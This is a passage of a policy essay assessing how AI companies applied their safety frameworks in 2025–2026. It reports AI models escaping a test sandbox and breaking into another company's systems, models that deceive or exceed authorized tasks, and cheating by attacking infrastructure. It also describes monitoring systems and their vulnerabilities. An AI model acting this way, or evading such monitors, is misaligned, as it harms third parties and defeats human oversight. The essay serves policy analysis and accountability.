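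Greenblatt suspected from the timing that Anthropic's security had met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company might have briefly broken its own policy. But he allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep.

Late changes can be reasonable, since a company learns more about a risk as it gets closer and may honestly conclude that a requirement was too strict. Greenblatt answered that published policies are useful largely because outsiders can criticize them before they apply. Eight days left little time for that, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a requirement because it honestly thought it was mistaken or because the change was convenient.

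The rule probably changed how Anthropic released Opus 4, since the company added costly protections while unsure whether the model had reached the threshold. However, Anthropic changed the part of the rule that covered insiders.

### xAI and Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025

xAI's policy of August 2025 contained an unusually exact limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 percent.

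xAI's explanation was that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. This isn't absurd, since programmers mostly want code that works. But they also rely on a coding model to report truthfully what it changed and whether the tests passed. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the score is just below the company's limit only if it measures dishonesty. Under that limit, a model could lie in nearly half the tests and still pass. The limit may have influenced how xAI trained Grok 4.1, but it didn't stop xAI from releasing the coding model.

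xAI revised its policy again on 30 June 2026, without a published account of what happened to the limit.

### OpenAI and Astra, July to September 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had rated Sol's cybersecurity capability "high". If it had rated either model "critical", its Preparedness Framework would have required adequate safeguards during development as well as before release.

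Several outside experts thought the models had reached the critical level. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the critical criteria. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed but conceded that the wording of the criteria left room for dispute. A model can meet them by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels", but it was unclear whether the flaws in this case qualified. It can also meet them with a new attack strategy against a well-defended target when given only a goal, which seems closer to what happened.

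OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report after a review. It later called Astra, which was not involved in the breach, the first model it had designated critical. This implies that OpenAI had not rated the July models critical.

The critics also objected to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the company's first model rated "high" for cybersecurity, but OpenAI released it without the protections against misalignment that its framework appeared to require for large-scale internal use at that rating. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the protections applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. According to Gallagher, it also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. The models in the July breach reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI would find it much harder to make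 the same argument again.

Monitoring was also incomplete. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI said it had concentrated on monitoring internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. METR and Redwood Research later reported vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

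OpenAI's response unfolded over about six weeks.

| Date, 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case; paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was critical; paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
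| 18 August | Said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra broadly |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the August measures as an application of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework and quotes a White House official saying OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration about the delay.

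The framework probably accounts for part of OpenAI's response. On 7 August the company had a published threshold to measure Astra against, and it acted the day after concluding that it could not rule out the critical level. But OpenAI linked the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face breach, and a company with no written policy might also have stopped to repair its test environments after its models attacked another company.

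It is also debatable whether OpenAI applied the rule in full. Under the framework's table of thresholds, OpenAI must "halt further development" at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI continued some Astra work under stricter controls, and on 18 August it was still putting its new security requirements in place. It can reply that it had not yet designated Astra critical. When it did, it announced in the same post that its safeguards were adequate, so it never officially had a critical model without them. Anthropic's 2025 rule would have left less room for this argument, because it counted unresolved doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold as a crossing.

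The delay and the safeguards were expensive for OpenAI, which wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small units of text a model processes, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored runs. Constantin overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", since the figure applies only to the monitored use of models and not to all of OpenAI's computing.

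OpenAI also published evidence for its decision to release Astra. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's own training, leaving other filters and account monitoring to catch it. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after the July breach and also trained Astra to respect such limits, so Astra could still misbehave in a situation OpenAI hadn't thought of.

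Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity features at first, which made the release narrower than "broadly" suggests. OpenAI warned other users that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Outside tests later supported the critical rating. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that Astra and its successor had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Sol had never compromised it. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and used no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do, but they don't show whether the public version's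 safeguards work.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, a safety chief at OpenAI, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

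The Preparedness Framework sets no maximum rate of deception and no minimum alignment score. Deceptive behavior falls mostly under its research categories, which do not automatically block a release. But in its reasoning about Astra, OpenAI says that a model with critical cyber skills could cause severe harm by acting without authorization, even if no user intends harm, and that its safeguards must cover this. If GPT-6.1 Astra had similar skills, poor alignment results would have been a good reason to find that the risk was not sufficiently minimized.

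Even then, the framework would have let OpenAI make up for poor alignment with closer monitoring or tighter limits on access. It required adequate safeguards but did not require OpenAI to withhold this model. OpenAI seems to have based its decision on an internal standard stricter, or at least more specific, than the published one. That is to OpenAI's credit, but outsiders can't hold the company to a standard they haven't seen, and OpenAI could lower it without revising any public document.

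Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, the same day OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and how to investigate incidents of misalignment. Such a rule would have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra during training, regardless of its cyber rating.

OpenAI described more of its practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. OpenAI divides its safeguards into three stages:

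- Research: contain models in isolated environments.
- Internal deployment: test the model's alignment and watch its behavior closely.
- External deployment: protect against both misuse and misalignment at scale.

OpenAI also says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It now trains models without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction from a person or system, not counting the time it takes to notice a problem.

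These are more concrete than most of the framework's text on misaligned models, but they describe what OpenAI does now, and the post doesn't include the framework's procedure for deciding whether a model may go ahead. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

### Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is meant to mark the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

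Anthropic was less confident in the private version, writing that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR, which had access to the private report, used one of its leading indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. If that figure was right, the public statement was accurate, but readers would hardly have guessed from it that Anthropic was so close to a factor of two.

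METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its first review of the subject, in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before being able to fully automate it.

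METR published a much larger study alongside the review on 5 November. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing around fifteen employees and examining internal data. The main results, as Bot Mutiny summarizes them, were these:

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
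| Growth of Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80 percent |

News reports tended to omit the qualification about tasks. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says simply that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR was uncertain how well benchmark scores on well-specified tasks reflect broader ability, and noted that models were increasingly reaching the maximum score on Anthropic's benchmarks.

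It is unclear from METR's figures whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. One of the policy's conditions is that progress must be at least twice what it would be if AI contributed little. Suppose progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, progress would then be 1.2 times the old rate, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7, just short of the required 2. Slightly different assumptions give the opposite answer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' study and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold.

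Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its speed could help competitors do the same, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment.

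METR's terms had improved in one respect. In October, it had done a smaller review of the August report's section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review. Anthropic made no redactions to it. For the November work, METR secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

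METR took no payment from Anthropic but did use free access to its models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company and acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have been useful evidence because Anthropic says it must stay at the frontier partly to do safety research.

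Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. In the previous version, it had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic said it based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

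Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had "activated" part of its policy. In 2025, activation meant new safeguards on a model. This time the automatic consequences mostly concerned reporting. For example, Anthropic must get an outside review if it redacts important information from a Risk Report on models past the threshold.

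Anthropic's duty to delay applies in only two situations, both of which depend on its competitors, and either would have been hard to show in November 2026. For example, Anthropic could hardly have claimed a clear lead when OpenAI had written in August that its internal research was progressing rapidly.

At the end of the month, Anthropic halted general releases of new advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the October prospectus that the company would take no unilateral steps to pace itself other than hosting outside evaluators. The halt is some evidence against that conclusion, but it applied to releases, not to training, where faster research would show first.

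### When written rules made a difference

| Case | What the written policy required | What the company did | Did the policy change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | ASL-3 safeguards unless the model was clearly below the threshold | Added them, after narrowing the security standard | Probably, except on insiders |
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | No deployment above 50 percent on MASK | Released it at 71.9 percent | No |
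| OpenAI, Astra | Adequate safeguards during development and before release | Paused some work, spent heavily on monitoring, then released it | Probably, together with the breach |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Adequate safeguards, but no alignment score | Shelved it | Unclear |
| Anthropic, research threshold | More outside review; delay only in two situations | Declared the threshold met, later halted general releases | Perhaps for disclosure; no clear link to the halt |

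The written rules seem to have worked best when the company already knew what to do. Anthropic had spent almost two years preparing ASL-3, and OpenAI could isolate its test environments and add monitoring. In both cases the policy led to spending and a delay of only weeks, after which the company released the model. No company has yet had to withhold a valuable model for a year because its policy required a safeguard that nobody could build.

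xAI's exemption for coding and OpenAI's argument about GPT-5.3-Codex followed a similar pattern. Each company had a rule that appeared to cover a model it wanted to release, and each explained at release that the rule meant something narrower. Gallagher describes a milder case at Google in February 2026. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent, yet Google said that its evaluations of the older model still applied. It later added that it had carried out further safety tests, but not that it had published them. No outside body could settle any of these disputes before the release.

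Companies also held back when no clear rule required it. Besides shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring to models below the critical level. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but in June 2026 the company released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". These decisions show that a company can be more careful than its policy requires. They also depend on who is in charge and how much a delay would cost at the time.

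### What would have happened without the policies?

Five cases from three companies can't show whether the policies caused the companies' actions, because companies act for several reasons at once and the policy is only one of them. When OpenAI slowed Astra, its models had just broken into another company and the White House was preparing a process for testing frontier models. When Anthropic declared in its prospectus that its research threshold had been met, it was about to sell shares, and securities law penalizes companies that hide important risks from investors. Without the policy, Anthropic would have had no threshold to declare, but the share sale may explain when and where it made the declaration.

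The companies also decide which cases the public hears about. They run most of the tests, judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and write the account of what they did. If staff judge that a model falls just below a threshold, the company makes no announcement, even if they are wrong. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the older rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. A strict rule can therefore reduce the number of reported crossings without making any model safer.

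The public cases could also understate what the policies achieve. If a company builds better security a year early because of a threshold, the protections are in place when the model is ready and nothing dramatic happens. An engineer who drops a risky experiment because the policy would forbid it may leave no public record.

Better evidence would compare similar models under different rules. In 2025 Greenblatt judged that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have crossed Anthropic's weapons threshold, but had much weaker protections. If so, Anthropic's stricter rule may explain the difference in protections. But this was one researcher's estimate, and a company cautious enough to write a strict rule might have added stronger protections without one.

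## What company leaders and staff say outside the policies

In 2026, company leaders and staff spoke more bluntly about losing control of AI, and sometimes about extinction, than their companies' safety policies do. Most of them wanted limits that would bind every developer. Some of these limits closely resemble promises that their own companies had made alone and later weakened.

### The employees' letter

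On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that the company wanted a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause the development of new frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that six days later Amodei asked for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and compared it to the rules for cars, airplanes and drugs.

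OpenAI's July breach then changed the company's tone too. Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to back international work on technology and governance that could "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The number of signatures rose from 1,134 (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) to 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

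Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark all signed the letter, so it was not a revolt against management. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it also did not call for an immediate slowdown. People could sign it because they expect extinction or merely because they think it prudent to be able to slow down. The letter therefore shows that many employees want the option of a slowdown, but not how many share the fear expressed in 2023.

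### Amodei's two essays

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in an essay, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, and so did Demis Hassabis (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*).

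Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its sabotage threshold might cover such a swarm, but a reader of the policy would hardly guess that the company's chief executive expected this disaster sooner than any other.

The essay proposed a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to taking the first step on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators access.

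In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. He suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

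He still opposed a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. This was less favorable to a pause than Anthropic's position in June, when the company treated a temporary, coordinated pause as a serious option. He added in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". This promise is broader than anything in Anthropic's current policy, since it makes no exception for competitors. But it has no test or deadline, and it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes.

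That month, besides halting general releases, Anthropic took two smaller steps without waiting for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can work on its successor, and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for the company's next model.

Even the longer wait might not achieve much. In the first essay, Amodei hoped that pacing could buy "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the idea in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These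 numbers depend on a speculative model, but it seems right that research would continue under a rule about the newest model.

### OpenAI on superintelligence, 2023 and 2026

Also on 30 November, Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would prefer no superintelligence to one built in a way that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Existential risk includes a permanent loss of that control, so this restates the 2023 warning.

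*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes two principles that the essay proposes. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

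| | *Governance of superintelligence*, 2023 | *People must remain in control of the future*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | "The possibility of existential risk" | Loss of human control over the future |
| What to limit | Yearly growth in capability at the frontier | Capability relative to people |
| Who would check | Eventually an international agency with inspectors | Not stated |
| Never building it | Not proposed; stopping it would be risky and difficult | Preferable to losing control |

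The 2026 post sets a stronger goal than the 2023 text but says less about how to achieve it. The 2023 limit on yearly growth would only postpone superintelligence, whereas the 2026 limit, which is relative to people, could in principle rule out some systems for good. But the 2023 text described an inspector. Constantin notes that the 2026 post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes called it a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, because the post does say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

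OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of progress. A lower score means the model gave a higher probability to the words that actually came next. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute. However, training by reward can make a model much better at pursuing long tasks without improving its perplexity, so a limit based on this measure alone could miss the skills that matter most for loss of control.

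According to the essay, even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This argument has no real counterpart in OpenAI's policies. The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's compliance document describe models that deceive people or evade monitoring. They would not clearly cover a model that did neither but made decisions nobody could follow well enough to overrule. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold might apply to such a model earlier, though for a different reason.

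OpenAI's public warnings had varied in strength. Its *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down. Its June 2026 policy agenda described frontier risk mainly in terms of cyberattacks and weapons, although it asked the government to monitor progress toward self-improving AI. By September, after the breach and the work on Astra, OpenAI's chief lobbyist was asking for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Concern inside the company may have been constant, but how much of it OpenAI expressed publicly depended on the occasion.

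### Resignations and personal estimates

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon also said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

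Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade", in a post quoted by The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

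Anthropic's Risk Reports could be accurate and its head of alignment science could still be right to be afraid. Under frontier safety policies, companies mostly assess models that exist or soon will, which leaves a gap. A company could correctly find that each model in a series poses little risk and still be heading toward one it can't control.

By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Amodei's September essay appeared four days after Coxon's announcement, though Berkowitz cautions that it wasn't necessarily a direct response.

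Statements like these are good evidence of what the speakers believe, particularly when they risk or give up something by speaking. Coxon gave up his equity to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which is hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt. Hubinger criticized his employer while choosing to stay. Their statements are much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is. Hubinger's post gives a probability without a calculation, and experts with similar knowledge give very different ones. Nobody can check Coxon's account of private conversations unless the executives confirm it. People who leave in alarm are also far more likely to get news coverage than colleagues who stay because they think the risk is under control, so a few resignations can't establish what most staff think.

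### Old promises as new demands

Several proposals from 2026 would restore, as a rule for everyone, something a company had earlier promised to do alone.

| Earlier commitment | Company's current policy | What its leaders now want |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: pause until safeguards are ready | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Government power to block training or releases |
| OpenAI: no further development above "high" after safeguards | Halt at "critical" until adequate safeguards are specified | Proof of safeguards at each shared threshold |
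| OpenAI: access for outside researchers and governments | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Mandatory independent assessment |
| Google DeepMind: hold or extra precautions if safeguards are late | No release, but no general hold on development | A body that reviews models before launch |

Anthropic is the clearest case. Amodei wants to give the government a power close to the duty that Anthropic removed from its own policy nine months earlier. The match is looser for Google DeepMind, because Hassabis reportedly favors a review of launches, which Google's policy already restricts.

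A law could stop a careless competitor, which one company's promise can't do. But a company's demand for a law binds nobody until a legislature acts, and the company loses nothing if the legislature never does. OpenAI has gone beyond demanding independent assessment by endorsing four California bills in September, two of them on outside assessors and auditors. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, admits that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of these bills. None of the four would let the state halt a model's development.

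Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". This is true of releases, but the framework clearly requires a halt to development only at the critical level, so Lehane's public statement goes further than the policy.

### Coordination, self-interest or disagreement?

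The companies say the concern never went away but no company can act on it alone. The employees' letter and Anthropic's case against a lone pause both rest on this argument. The argument fits Anthropic's 14-day wait rather well, because a company held back by competition would do a little alone and ask for the rest to be required by law. OpenAI can also point to September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped a training sandbox. But competition doesn't explain every weakened promise. Google could name the people who can block a release, and xAI could explain its revisions, without falling behind competitors.

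Critics suspect a commercial motive. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to protect itself from competition. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya had made a similar criticism of the September essay, which he thought would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes regulation but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown can benefit the company in the lead. Anthropic's share price also rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of its speed limit, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of motive.

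The proposals give mixed support to the charge of regulatory capture. According to the passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for the opposite. OpenAI's June agenda fits the charge better, since it supported a federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks. Yet Lehane wants the strictest rules to apply only to the few richest developers and to spare startups. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", but that suggestion fits poorly with the equity Coxon gave up.

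On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026). The suit gives the companies a practical reason to ask for government action, because rivals who agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei had already asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

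The gap between what leaders say and what company policies say owes more to the kind of document than to who is speaking. An executive can express a fear in an essay without promising anything, whereas a sentence in a policy may oblige the company to delay a product. The resignations of Coxon and Robinson give some support to another possibility, that the people who are worried are not the people who write the policies. But Amodei signed the letter, wrote both essays and helps decide under Anthropic's policy whether a model's risks are acceptable. Altman signed the extinction statement and runs OpenAI, whose framework no longer mentions existential risk.

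Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but objects that it is still racing toward superintelligence while asking for a slower race. Amodei says he hopes to formalize the company's voluntary steps over time. The 14-day wait would be an easy one to start with because it already has a set length and a trigger, but the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy still in force on 2 December predates it by almost five months.
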